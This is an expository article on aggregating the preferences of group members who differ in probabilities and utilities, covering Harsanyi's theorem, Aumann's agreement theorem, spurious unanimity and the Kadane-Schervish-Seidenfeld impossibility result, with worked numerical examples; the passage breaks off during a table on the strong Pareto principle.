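# Aggregating agents with different beliefs: the Pareto impossibility results and the ways around them

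## Beliefs, values and the rule of respecting unanimity

Preference aggregation under uncertainty is the study of how to combine the preferences of several agents, the *members* of a group, into one ranking when nobody knows what each option will lead to. It lies between decision theory, which concerns how one agent should choose, and social choice theory, which concerns how a group should choose. Its central question is whether a group whose members disagree about facts and values can act like one rational agent while respecting everything they agree on. The group may be a committee, a household, a firm, a state or the competing parts of one mind.

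Economists often treat households, firms and governments as single rational agents. Dietrich (2021) points out in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that they usually do so without modelling the people inside, and it would be reassuring to know that such an agent could arise from members who disagree. The theory is also useful to a *planner*, an outside evaluator who ranks options for the group and may want a fair way to turn many opinions into one decision. Coherence matters in practice too, because a group that revises its preferences incoherently cannot keep to a plan, and others can lead it through a series of bets that loses money whatever happens.

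### Acts, states and expected utility

Suppose Ada and Ben own a field together and must decide what to grow. The summer will be dry or wet. These are the two *states* of the world, and each determines the outcome of every choice. An *act* is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each state. The table shows two acts, with a number for how much each owner values each outcome.

| Act | Dry summer | Wet summer |
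|---|---|---|
| Plant vines | Good vintage (Ada 10, Ben 6) | Ruined vintage (Ada 0, Ben 0) |
| Sow barley | Ordinary harvest (Ada 6, Ben 5) | Ordinary harvest (Ada 6, Ben 5) |

The numbers are *utilities*, which are defined in terms of gambles. Ada's 6 for an ordinary harvest means that she is indifferent between that harvest for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the good vintage and a 40 per cent chance of the ruined one. The zero and the unit of her scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

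If Ada thinks a dry summer has probability 0.7, her expected utility from vines is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Barley gives her 6 in either state, so she prefers vines. Ben, with the same forecast, gets 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 from vines and 5 from barley, so he prefers barley. In general, an agent with probabilities *q* and utilities *u* gives an act *f* the value

V(f) = q(s₁)·u(f(s₁)) + … + q(sₖ)·u(f(sₖ)),

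where s₁ to sₖ are the states. Ranking acts by this number is *subjective expected utility*, "subjective" because the probabilities are the agent's own.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this rule its standard foundation in 1954. He started from preferences among acts described without probabilities, and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven axioms ranks acts as if by the formula above. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, stress that the preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, which justifies reading the probabilities as the agent's beliefs. Two agents with different preferences will typically have different probabilities, and the axioms allow this.

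### Versions of the Pareto principle

The rule of respecting unanimity bears the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It comes in several strengths.

- *Pareto indifference*: if every member is indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent too.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every member strictly prefers one act to another, so does the group.
- *Strong Pareto*: Pareto indifference holds, and in addition the group strictly prefers one act to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference.

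The principle concerns preferences, and Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, distinguishes it from two more familiar ideas, respecting unanimous votes and improving everyone's welfare. A unanimous vote need not express a unanimous preference, because electors can all vote for a candidate whom some of them like least, for strategic reasons. Satisfying everyone's preferences need not raise everyone's welfare, because a smoker may prefer to go on smoking although stopping would be better for them on the whole. Much of the principle's intuitive appeal seems to come from these two ideas. It still has considerable appeal without them, because a group that violates it chooses an act when every member prefers another available one.

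Under uncertainty, the principle also divides into *ex ante* and *ex post* versions. The ex ante Pareto principle applies unanimity to acts, before anyone knows the state, with each member judging by their own probabilities and utilities. The ex post principle applies it only to outcomes. Ada and Ben both rank the good vintage above the ordinary harvest and the ordinary harvest above the ruined vintage, so the ex post principle requires the group to rank the three outcomes in that order. It doesn't settle the choice between vines and barley. If Ben becomes more confident of a dry summer than Ada and gives it probability 0.9, he values vines at 5.4 and barley at 5. Both owners then prefer vines, so the ex ante principle requires the group to plant them.

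A sure outcome is an act with the same result in every state, so a group that respects ex ante unanimity also respects unanimity about outcomes. The reverse does not hold, so the ex ante principle is more demanding. It is also more doubtful, because members can agree on an act for opposed reasons, which Mongin calls spurious unanimity.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved the result from which the later work starts. He used the older framework of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which the options are lotteries: lists of outcomes with the probabilities already attached. Suppose that each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the group does too, and that Pareto indifference holds. Then there are fixed numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery *p*,

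W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where W is the group's utility and U₁ to Uₙ are the members'. Group utility is a weighted sum of member utilities, up to a constant.

Pareto indifference covers only cases in which every member is indifferent, yet the conclusion fixes how the group must trade one member's gain against another's loss. In *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, Coulhon and Mongin (1989), who found Harsanyi's own proof faulty, give a short one whose idea needs little mathematics. If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, every member is indifferent between them, and so is the group. Group utility therefore depends only on the list of member utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member values the toss at the midpoint of the values they give the two lotteries, and so does the group, since it too maximizes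 expected utility. The same reasoning applies to a coin with any odds. So the function that turns member utilities into group utility maps every mixture of member utilities to the same mixture of group utilities, and the only functions that do this are weighted sums plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show the same thing with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one gamble, a coin decides whether both get their favoured fruit or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets their favoured fruit while the other gets a coconut. Both gambles give each person an even chance of their favoured fruit, so each is indifferent between them, and the group must be indifferent as well. If the group's value for two coconuts is set at zero, the value of pleasing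 both equals the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

This step can conflict with a concern for equality. Ann and Bob always fare alike in the first gamble and never do in the second, so someone who cares about equality of outcomes may well prefer the first. Mongin and Pivato give a sharper example with two fair coin tosses. The first decides which of two people gets a utility of 9 and which gets 81, and the second does the same with 25 and 64. Each person's expected utility is 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. A planner who adds up the square roots of the final utilities, a common way of favouring equality, gets 12 from the first toss and 13 from the second however the coin lands, and so prefers the second. This conflict arises even though everyone agrees on the probabilities.

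To apply the theorem to Ada and Ben, suppose both give a dry summer a probability of 0.7. With equal weights, the group's utility is 16 for a good vintage, 11 for an ordinary harvest and 0 for a ruined vintage. Vines are worth 0.7 × 16 = 11.2, the sum of Ada's 7 and Ben's 4.2, and barley is worth 11, so the group plants vines. Doubling Ben's weight makes vines worth 15.4 and barley 16, so the group plants barley instead. Harsanyi's premises don't determine which weights are right. The weights also depend on the scales of the utilities: if Ada's utilities were all twice as large, halving her weight would give the same group ranking. For this reason, and because utilities defined by gambles may not measure welfare, the economist Amartya Sen and others have disputed Harsanyi's view that the theorem supports utilitarianism.

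Even the signs of the weights depend on the version of the Pareto principle. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, in effect consider a two-member group that ranks everything in the opposite order to its first member, while its second member is indifferent about everything. The group satisfies Pareto indifference, and also weak Pareto because the second member never strictly prefers anything, but the first member's weight is negative. Strong Pareto excludes this group, and De Meyer and Mongin prove that one can always choose strictly positive weights when strong Pareto holds.

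### The premise that fails

Harsanyi's framework assumes that all members face the same probabilities, because the probabilities are part of the lotteries. This assumption is easy to miss because no axiom states it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, call it rather restrictive, since much real disagreement is about facts. Nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people differ greatly over how to achieve them. Representing such disagreement requires Savage's framework, in which each member has their own probabilities.

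The algebra shows where the shared probabilities did their work. Let x₁ and x₂ be an act's outcomes in a dry and a wet summer. If both owners put a dry summer at 0.7, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is

0.7·[a₁u₁(x₁) + a₂u₂(x₁)] + 0.3·[a₁u₁(x₂) + a₂u₂(x₂)].

This is itself an expected utility, with group probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the expression in brackets as the group's utility for each outcome. If Ada's probability is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.4, there is no common probability to factor out. If the owners have the same utilities and differ only in their forecasts, the utilities can be factored out instead. The group then keeps those utilities and uses a weighted average of the owners' probabilities, a method known as *linear pooling*. When the owners differ in both, neither can be factored out, and for two members no compromise satisfies all the remaining premises.

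### Why rational members can go on disagreeing

If Ada and Ben are rational and talk for long enough, their probabilities might converge, and Harsanyi's theorem would then apply. The best-known argument for this is a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann. An agent's *prior* is their probabilities before they receive any private information, and their *posterior* is their probabilities after updating on it. An event is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

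The proof works by averaging. The smallest event that is common knowledge between Ada and Ben divides into the pieces of information Ada might have received. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it is the same on every piece. Her probability given the whole event is an average of these equal posteriors, so it has the same value. The same argument, applied to Ben's possible pieces of information, shows that his posterior equals his probability given the whole event. Ada and Ben share a prior, so their probabilities given that event are the same, and their posteriors must be equal.

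Knowing each other's posteriors is not enough to guarantee agreement; the posteriors must be common knowledge, which is a stronger condition. In a card version of Aumann's counterexample, someone draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4. Ada learns whether the number is in the lower pair or the upper pair, and Ben learns only whether it is 4. The card is 1, and each is asked the probability that it is 1 or 4. Ada knows it is 1 or 2, so she says one half. Ben knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so he says one third. Ada can work out Ben's answer, and Ben can work out hers, since she would say one half whichever pair she had learned. But for all Ben knows the card is 3, in which case Ada could not tell whether his answer was one third or 1, so his posterior is not common knowledge.

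Ada and Ben can close this gap by talking. If Ben announces his probability of one third, everyone learns that the card is not 4. If Ada had seen the upper pair, she would now know that the card is 3, and her probability would drop to zero. She stays at one half, so Ben learns that the card is 1 or 2 and moves to one half as well. Aumann expected such exchanges to continue until the two posteriors are equal, even when neither person reveals the evidence behind their figure.

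The common prior is probably the condition that real groups most often fail to meet. Harsanyi defended it in 1968, arguing that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was more guarded. He said his own result might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, but added that they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman 2014) shows that the proof relies on further conditions. For instance, the two people must have common knowledge of which prior they share and that each updates on it by the rules of probability. Lederman constructs cases in which a natural weakening of any one of these conditions allows two people with the same prior, and common knowledge of each other's posteriors,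 to hold different posteriors. He is reluctant to call scientists irrational for still disagreeing after decades of debate, or jurors for still disagreeing after sincerely arguing out a long trial.

Persistent disagreement does not by itself show that people have different priors. Whether they do may not matter much to a group that has to act now, since its members' probabilities differ either way. It matters more when judging what further discussion could achieve. Aumann observed that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not when the differences lie in the priors themselves. If Ada and Ben began with different priors about the weather, they can share every record they have and still disagree about the field.

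## How opposite disagreements produce agreement

Ada and Ben may still disagree about the summer and also want different things. These two differences can cancel out, so that the owners agree on what to do.

Suppose that by autumn Ada and Ben will have enough money for either a tractor or a barn. Ada wants the tractor and Ben wants the barn. Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.7 and Ben gives it 0.4. A neighbour suggests buying the tractor if the summer is dry and the barn if it is wet. Both like the plan because each expects to get the purchase they want. If each values that purchase at 1 and the other at 0, the plan is worth 0.7 to Ada and 0.6 to Ben. The reverse plan, a barn if dry and a tractor if wet, is worth 0.3 to Ada and 0.4 to Ben.

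Mongin gives the general form. Let E be an event, and let c and c′ be two outcomes. Member 1 thinks E likelier than not and prefers c to c′. Member 2 thinks E less likely than not and prefers c′ to c. Act *a* yields c if E happens and c′ otherwise, while act *b* does the reverse. Then for each member i,

Pᵢ(E)·Uᵢ(c) + Pᵢ(not E)·Uᵢ(c′) > Pᵢ(E)·Uᵢ(c′) + Pᵢ(not E)·Uᵢ(c).

The left side is the expected utility of *a* and the right side that of *b*. Their difference is a product:

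[Pᵢ(E) − Pᵢ(not E)] × [Uᵢ(c) − Uᵢ(c′)].

Both factors are positive for member 1 and negative for member 2, so the product is positive for each and both members prefer *a*. This is the standard case of spurious unanimity, because the members agree on the act but oppose each other on both probabilities and utilities, which are an agent's only reasons for preferring an act in expected utility theory.

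### Why small differences are enough

In Savage's framework, the construction works whenever the members' probabilities differ, even if they are on the same side of one half. Savage's axioms imply that an agent can divide any event of positive probability into parts of any relative size. A theorem by Lyapunov, which Gilboa and colleagues use in their proofs, extends this to several agents at once, so any event contains a part that all of them regard as the same share of it.

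Say Ada gives an early frost a probability of 0.30 and Ben gives it 0.28. Let E be the event that the frost comes early, or that it doesn't and a fair ten-sided die shows 1, 2 or 3. Ada's probability for E is 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.51, and Ben's is 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.496. Ada thinks E is more likely than not and Ben thinks it is less likely than not, so both will accept a plan that gives Ada her tractor if E happens and Ben his barn if it doesn't. Any chance between about 28.6 and 30.5 per cent would work in place of the die's 30, so this one small difference produces infinitely many cases. The only other requirement is two outcomes that the members rank in opposite orders.

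Mongin suspected but did not prove that such cases arise in any theory that treats beliefs and desires as independent reasons for acting and covers a wide enough range of acts. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example outside standard expected utility. Two politicians share the same range of probabilities, from 0.2 to 0.8, and still agree on a reform for opposed reasons.

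### A duel and a panel of experts

Gilboa and colleagues describe the best-known example, a duel. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight, and either can still back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who puts his chance of winning at p expects a utility of p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5 from the fight, so he prefers to fight if p is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Each man puts his own chance at 85 per cent and so expects a utility of 0.10. Because both prefer to fight, the ex ante Pareto principle requires society to rank the duel above no duel.

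The two chances add up to 170 per cent, so at least one man is badly wrong. If they shared a forecast, at least one would stay at home, since they cannot both have a chance of winning above 5/6. Whoever wins, the utilities will be 1 and −5, an average of −2. Averaging assumes that the two men's utilities can be compared, but the total is negative even with unequal weights, unless one man counts for at least five times as much as the other. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that society should forbid it. They go on to limit the Pareto condition to acts whose probabilities everyone agrees on.

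The same thing can happen in larger groups. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* mentions two sides that agree to go to war when both are confident. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters choosing a rule for deciding on an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two thirds of the electorate agrees with them, so everyone backs a two-thirds rule.

In the duel, the people who agree also bear the consequences. In 1968 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a different kind of case, in which a decision maker asks a panel of experts how likely and how desirable various results are. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* gives a modified version with two experts, two options and two states.

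| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of x in states 1, 2 | Utility of y in states 1, 2 | Expected utility of x | Expected utility of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 0.45 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Both experts recommend y. A decision maker who averages their probabilities and their utilities will choose x, and Raiffa thought this procedure was correct. Option x has the higher average utility in both states, so the decision maker would choose it whatever the probabilities, and averaging them does not cause the reversal. The choice does depend on how the utilities are averaged. Option x has the higher average in both states as long as Bob's weight is between 3/7 and 9/7 of Alice's, and outside that range the choice can depend on the probabilities.

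Gilboa and colleagues treat the duel and the panel as similar. Metschl doubts this, because society can form its own view of a duel, whereas Raiffa's decision maker has only the experts' opinions. A decision maker who follows the experts in choosing y must either adopt one expert's probabilities and utilities, which seems arbitrary, or choose y without any combined judgement that supports it.

### Mongin's argument against deferring to such agreement

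Mongin wrote his paper for a conference in 1997, and it had influenced the field before *Economics and Philosophy* published it, online in 2015 and in print in 2016. His main example is a bridge between two countries. L is poor and has old crafts, simple farming and a peaceful social life. T, across the river, has grown rich quickly at the expense of its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for the bridge as soon as the people of L agree to it. Some of them believe the bridge will bring in a great many goods, people and techniques from T, and they hope these will replace a way of life they consider backward. The rest believe L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so they expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening a way of life they treasure. Everyone in L wants the bridge, but Mongin holds that their unanimity carries no normative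 weight and that the organisation should not base its case for funding on it.

The argument assumes that a planner should have reasons for ranking one option above another. Mongin denies that people's preferences are reasons in themselves. A preference may express only a taste, which a planner must weigh against other things, and the people who want a bridge may not have considered how it will redirect trade. The Pareto principle is also individualistic, in that it gives the planner no views of their own to add. The planner must therefore work from the members' reasons for their preferences. When those reasons conflict, the planner needs a rule for deciding between them, which the Pareto principle does not provide. So the members' agreement commits the planner neither to favouring the bridge nor to opposing it.

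Mongin assumes throughout that the members are rational and can defend their preferences. He does not need to assume that the planner maximizes expected utility, as the impossibility theorems do. He separately objects to unanimity when members have private information, even if they agree for the same reasons.

Mongin's argument seems to hold up well against the reply that the members' reasons do not conflict where it matters, because each member's beliefs and values together support the same act. That reply works for two doctors who diagnose different illnesses but prescribe the same drug. The patient has good grounds for taking it, because the doctors share an aim, the patient's recovery, and differ only about the facts. Ada and Ben differ about both, so a planner can combine one owner's forecast with the other's wishes. With Ada's forecast and Ben's wish for a barn, the best plan is a barn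 if the summer is dry, and with Ben's forecast and Ada's wish for a tractor, it is a tractor if the summer is wet. Of the four possible combinations, two favour the neighbour's plan and two favour its reverse. The agreement would settle the matter if the planner knew that one owner was right about everything, but the planner has no particular reason to expect this, since a good forecaster need not have the better claim to choose the purchase.

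Mongin's argument is less convincing when he extends it to decisions without uncertainty. Suppose everyone in L knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Those Mongin calls cynics welcome the end of tradition but regret the comfort, because the poor will then demand a larger part in politics. The sentimentalists welcome the comfort but regret the loss of tradition. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin again concludes that the planner need not endorse their common preference, and must decide independently whether the two effects are good or bad.

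Suppose the cynics value the end of tradition at 3 and the comfort at −1, while the sentimentalists value them at −1 and 3. The bridge is then worth 2 to each group, so any weighted sum with positive weights favours it. A planner who adds up utilities therefore foresees a gain from the bridge, whereas in the duel the same planner foresees a loss whoever wins. To reject the bridge on the members' own values, the planner would have to combine the cynics' dislike of comfort with the sentimentalists' dislike of losing tradition, which seems hard to justify.

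The extension also casts doubt on many ordinary agreements. Metschl cites the philosopher Isaac Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who both prefer a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion to having no plan. Political coalitions often depend on such bargains. Mongin suggests that economists resist his conclusion out of habit, because they analyse the sources of preferences only under uncertainty and otherwise take preferences as given. That habit may explain their resistance, but it doesn't show that agreement on an outcome everyone foresees is worthless when people value its parts differently.

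### The case for respecting agreement whatever its grounds

Political philosophers disagree about whether the members of a society need common reasons for a policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* distinguishes consensus theorists, some of whom require reasons that everyone shares, from convergence theorists, who require only that each point of view gives good grounds for the policy. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, defends a similar practice in law, where people often agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on fundamental principles. He thinks this promotes social stability and lets diverse people show one another respect. These views support Levi's pair and perhaps the people of L. They support the duellists less because, although people can reasonably live by different principles, two men cannot both have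 an 85 per cent chance of winning the same fight.

The finance economist Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, defends agreements between people with opposed beliefs. He imagines two investors who want to bet against each other, know they are doing so only because their beliefs differ, and harm no one else. He sees little philosophical justification for stopping them, although he is open to rules for gambling addicts when doctors can demonstrate the addiction. He also asks why a difference in beliefs should count against a trade when a difference in tastes does not, since both are part of a person's preferences.

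Choices alone may not reveal whether people differ in their beliefs or in their values. Ada gives a dry summer a probability of 0.7. She makes the same choices as someone who gives it 0.5 but values every outcome 1.4 times as much in a dry summer and 0.6 times as much in a wet one, because 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If Ben's choices have a similar explanation, the two owners may agree about the weather. Mongin excludes this possibility by assuming that the utility of an outcome does not depend on the state. The problem is serious for a regulator who sees only trades, but matters less in a small group whose members can tell one another what they expect.

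Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, object that a planner who ignores members' beliefs is paternalistic, and they compare the duel with a similar case in which overruling the members' agreement seems wrong. A father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever of them does better in the next school test. The children measure their welfare in years at university. Each puts their own chance of coming first at one third, so each expects 8/3 years (about 2.7) from the contest and prefers the certain three. A planner who adds up the years prefers the contest, because it gives eight in total instead of six. As in the duel, the children have opposed interests and incompatible beliefs. Their beliefs are incompatible because the chances they give themselves add up to only two thirds.

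The example is less clear than it looks, because the plan that both children prefer is also the equal one. A father who cared about fairness might choose it even if each child had a correct forecast of one half and expected four years from the contest. Still, the example suggests that the duel is horrifying partly because one of the men dies, and not only because they have opposed reasons for fighting. Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a rule that mixes the average of the members' own expected utilities with the planner's expected utility. If the members' average has a weight between 3/4 and 20/21, the rule forbids the duel and favors paying for both degrees.

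A formal argument for leaving such agreements alone comes from Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*. They impose three conditions on a regulator who decides which mutually acceptable trades to permit:

- The regulator permits any trade between people with the same beliefs.
- If it permits several separate trades of this kind, it also permits them all together.
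- If it permits two unrelated trades together, it permits each of them alone.

They prove that only a regulator who permits everything satisfies all three. In their example, Ann and Bill have no risks to insure but want to bet a dollar on the price of oil because they disagree about it. Cai shares Ann's beliefs and Djal shares Bill's, and Cai and Djal would each lose heavily in one of the two states. Ann can insure Cai, and Bill can insure Djal. The regulator permits each of these trades, and so permits them together. The dollars that change hands are the same as if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. By the third condition, the regulator must then permit the bet between Ann and Bill on its own.

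The argument depends heavily on redescribing the trades this way. When the regulator permitted the combined arrangement, Ann and Bill were taking over risks that Cai and Djal wanted to shed. Once Cai and Djal leave, only a bet remains, and a regulator who dislikes bets can say that the situation has changed. So the theorem mainly shows which conditions an opponent of speculative bets has to reject.

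### Permission, endorsement and who bears the consequences

Part of the dispute disappears if one separates permitting an act from judging it better. Mongin contrasts the Pareto principle with *democratic sovereignty*, which holds that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. Democratic sovereignty concerns what citizens decide, not what they prefer, so even a unanimous strategic vote can be legitimate. Mongin thinks spurious agreement creates some difficulty for this principle, but not enough to call it into question. So the people of L may be entitled to their bridge if they vote for it, and the duellists may have a right to fight. It does not follow that an outside planner must rank the bridge or the duel above the alternative.

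This reply works best when there is an outside planner. When the group itself has to act, refusing to endorse what every member prefers can mean refusing to do it. Metschl notes that members might insist on their unanimous choice even when they know that it rests on radically different beliefs and values. If Ada and Ben each understand why the other likes the neighbour's plan, and both still want it, the group has no member on whose behalf it could reject the plan.

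Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, holds that the weight unanimity carries depends on the members' relation to the decision. He describes two people who, unlike the duellists, want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. They are considering an investment that returns ten times the stake if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. One person gives the two events probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the other gives them 10 and 90. Both therefore put the chance of success at 9 per cent and want to decline. If they average their probabilities for each event, however, they get 50 per cent for both, which makes the chance of success 25 per cent and the investment attractive.

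Suppose first that they would share the profits, which makes the decision one of *shared self-interest*, and that each knows the other's opinions. Nehring thinks they should decline, as the Pareto principle requires. Telling them to act on the 25 per cent would mean telling both to abandon their considered beliefs. He defends their agreement in two ways. The pluralist defence is that rational people can have different priors, so disagreement is not evidence of error. The liberal defence is that people have a right to make their own mistakes, even if one of the two is irrational.

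Now suppose they are trustees managing the money for a child. Nehring finds both defences weak in this case of *shared responsibility*. Nobody has a right to make mistakes with a child's money. Neither trustee has to believe the 25 per cent figure, because it belongs to the group and summarizes what the two judgements contribute to the decision. All the evidence about the investment is evidence about one event or the other. Nehring therefore thinks it irrelevant that each trustee is pessimistic about a different event, although this is why both decline.

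He finds the same pattern in court. A panel of three judges must award damages if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and thereby caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different condition, so each would deny damages. But two of the three judges accept each condition, so a panel that votes on the conditions separately will award damages even though all three judges would deny them.

The reversal in the investment example depends on averaging the probabilities of each event separately. If the trustees average their probabilities for success itself, they get 9 per cent and decline. Nehring objects that the group's probability for success would then no longer follow from its probabilities for the two events. But his own method has a strange consequence, as he acknowledges. A trustee acting alone should decline, but the same trustee acting with a colleague should invest, although neither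 has learned anything new. He suggests that the group must be an agent in its own right, with beliefs that are not those of its members. Readers who find this hard to accept can still keep the distinction between self-interest and responsibility, which does not depend on any particular way of combining probabilities.

By this distinction, the duellists' agreement carries more weight than the experts', because the duellists risk their own lives while the experts advise someone else. The bridge is a mixed case, since the people of L will have to live with it, but so will their descendants, and an outside organisation is paying. Nehring leaves such cases open. Ada and Ben are spending their own money on their own field, so both the pluralist and the liberal defence apply to their agreement on the neighbour's plan.

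## Why two people who disagree have no expected-utility compromise

Suppose two people each maximize expected utility but differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. They want a group ranking that respects every preference they share, whatever their reasons for it. In *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, first published in 1989, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) showed that, outside one special case, the only expected-utility rankings that do this are the two people's own. The pair can therefore almost never find a compromise ranking, with probabilities between their own and utilities that reflect both sets of values. A group preference that copies one member's is called an *autocratic solution*.

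### Dick, Jane and a rectangle of candidates

The example in the 1989 paper has three rewards. Dick and Jane agree on which is best and which is worst, so both can assign the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. They disagree about the utility of the middle reward, r, and about how likely an event E is.

| | Probability of E | Utility of r |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 |

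The group needs its own probability P for E and its own utility U for r. Both members prefer the best reward to the worst, so by weak Pareto the group does too, and we can also set its utilities for those two rewards to 1 and 0. We now need to find which pairs (P, U) fit the members' shared preferences.

The options are bets of a kind that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. First E either happens or doesn't, like a horse winning a race, and then a lottery decides the reward. Everyone accepts the lottery odds, so the only probability the members disagree about is that of E.

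A bet that pays the best reward if E happens and the worst if it doesn't is worth 0.1 to Dick, 0.3 to Jane and P to the group. Both members prefer this bet to any lottery ticket that gives less than a 10 per cent chance of the best reward and otherwise the worst. The group must agree, so P is at least 0.1. Both also prefer any ticket with a chance above 30 per cent to the bet, so P is at most 0.3. Comparing the tickets with r for certain shows in the same way that U lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

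Given these shared preferences, the group's P and U must lie in a rectangle with Dick at the lower left corner and Jane at the upper right. The midpoint, where P is 0.2 and U is 0.25, satisfies every condition so far.

### Bets that both accept for opposite reasons

A second family of bets rules out the midpoint. The table shows one pair from such a family. Anyone who doesn't win the listed reward gets the worst reward.

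| | If E happens | If E doesn't happen | Worth to Dick | Worth to Jane | Worth at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 80% chance of r | 3.6% chance of the best | 0.0404 | 0.1212 | 0.0688 |
| Bet B | 21.4% chance of the best | 20% chance of r | 0.0394 | 0.1202 | 0.0828 |

Dick and Jane both prefer A, by 0.001. A group at the midpoint prefers B, so it violates weak Pareto.

Dick and Jane prefer A for opposite reasons. Dick values r so little that, if E happens, he would rather have B's 21.4 per cent chance of the best reward than A's 80 per cent chance of r. He chooses A because he expects E not to happen, and in that case A's 3.6 per cent chance of the best reward is worth more to him than B's 20 per cent chance of r. Jane values r much more, so for her A is better if E happens and worse if it doesn't. She chooses A because she gives E a high enough probability. Averaging their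 utilities makes r worth too little for A to be better if E happens and too much for A to be better if it doesn't. B is therefore better in both cases, just as averaging the utilities in Raiffa's panel made the rejected option better in both states.

To turn this one pair into a family, let ε be a small positive number. If E fails, A gives a chance of 0.035 + ε of the best reward, and if E happens, B gives a chance of 0.215 − ε. The table uses ε = 0.001. For any P and U, the value of A minus the value of B is

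P·(0.8U − 0.215 + ε) + (1 − P)·(0.035 + ε − 0.2U) = (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) − 0.015 + ε.

The two factors are −0.1 and −0.15 for Dick, and 0.1 and 0.15 for Jane. Their product is 0.015 for both, so each member prefers A by exactly ε. Mongin's formula for spurious unanimity has the same structure, except that its dividing line for probabilities is one half instead of 0.2, which is halfway between the two members' probabilities here.

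The group must also prefer A, which requires

(P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) > 0.015 − ε.

At the midpoint the left side is zero, so the midpoint fails for every ε up to 0.015. The left side is even lower, at −0.015, if we combine Dick's probability with Jane's utility or Jane's probability with Dick's utility. Pooling only the probabilities and keeping Dick's utilities also fails, because with P at 0.2 the left side is again zero.

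Setting ε at 0.001 leaves two small regions inside the rectangle. In the one near Dick, P is below 0.107 and U is below 0.11. In the one near Jane, P is above 0.293 and U is above 0.39. With ε at 0.0001, each region extends about a tenth as far from its corner. Dick and Jane prefer A for every positive ε, so the group must satisfy the inequality for every positive ε, which requires the product to be at least 0.015. Inside the rectangle, P is at most 0.1 from 0.2 and U is at most 0.15 from 0.25, so the product reaches 0.015 only at Dick's corner, where P and U are both at their minimum, and at Jane's, where both are at their maximum.

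Dick and Jane may never be offered bets this contrived, and a group that faces only a few choices may find a compromise that fits all of them. But the pair in the table and the simple bets that fix the rectangle are enough to force the group to think almost exactly like Dick or almost exactly like Jane.

The proof needs both genuine agreement, where people share the same reasons, and spurious agreement, where their reasons conflict. Dick and Jane agree on the simple bets for the same reasons, since both think E has a probability above 9 per cent and both prefer the best reward. Their reasons conflict only in the choice between A and B. Mongin finds that the impossibility theorems generally apply the Pareto principle to at least one agreement of each kind. Someone who thinks that agreement for opposed reasons should not count can accept the rectangle and reject the inequality.

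### Why strong Pareto leaves nothing

Weak Pareto leaves two solutions, and strong Pareto eliminates both. Two choices between r and a lottery ticket are enough to show this.

| Choice | Dick | Jane | What strong Pareto requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| r for certain, or a 10% chance of the best reward | Indifferent (0.1 and 0.1) | Prefers r (0.4 to 0.1) | The group prefers r |
| r for certain, or a 40% chance of the best reward | Prefers the ticket (0.4 to 0.1) | Indifferent (0.4 and 0.4) | The group prefers the ticket |

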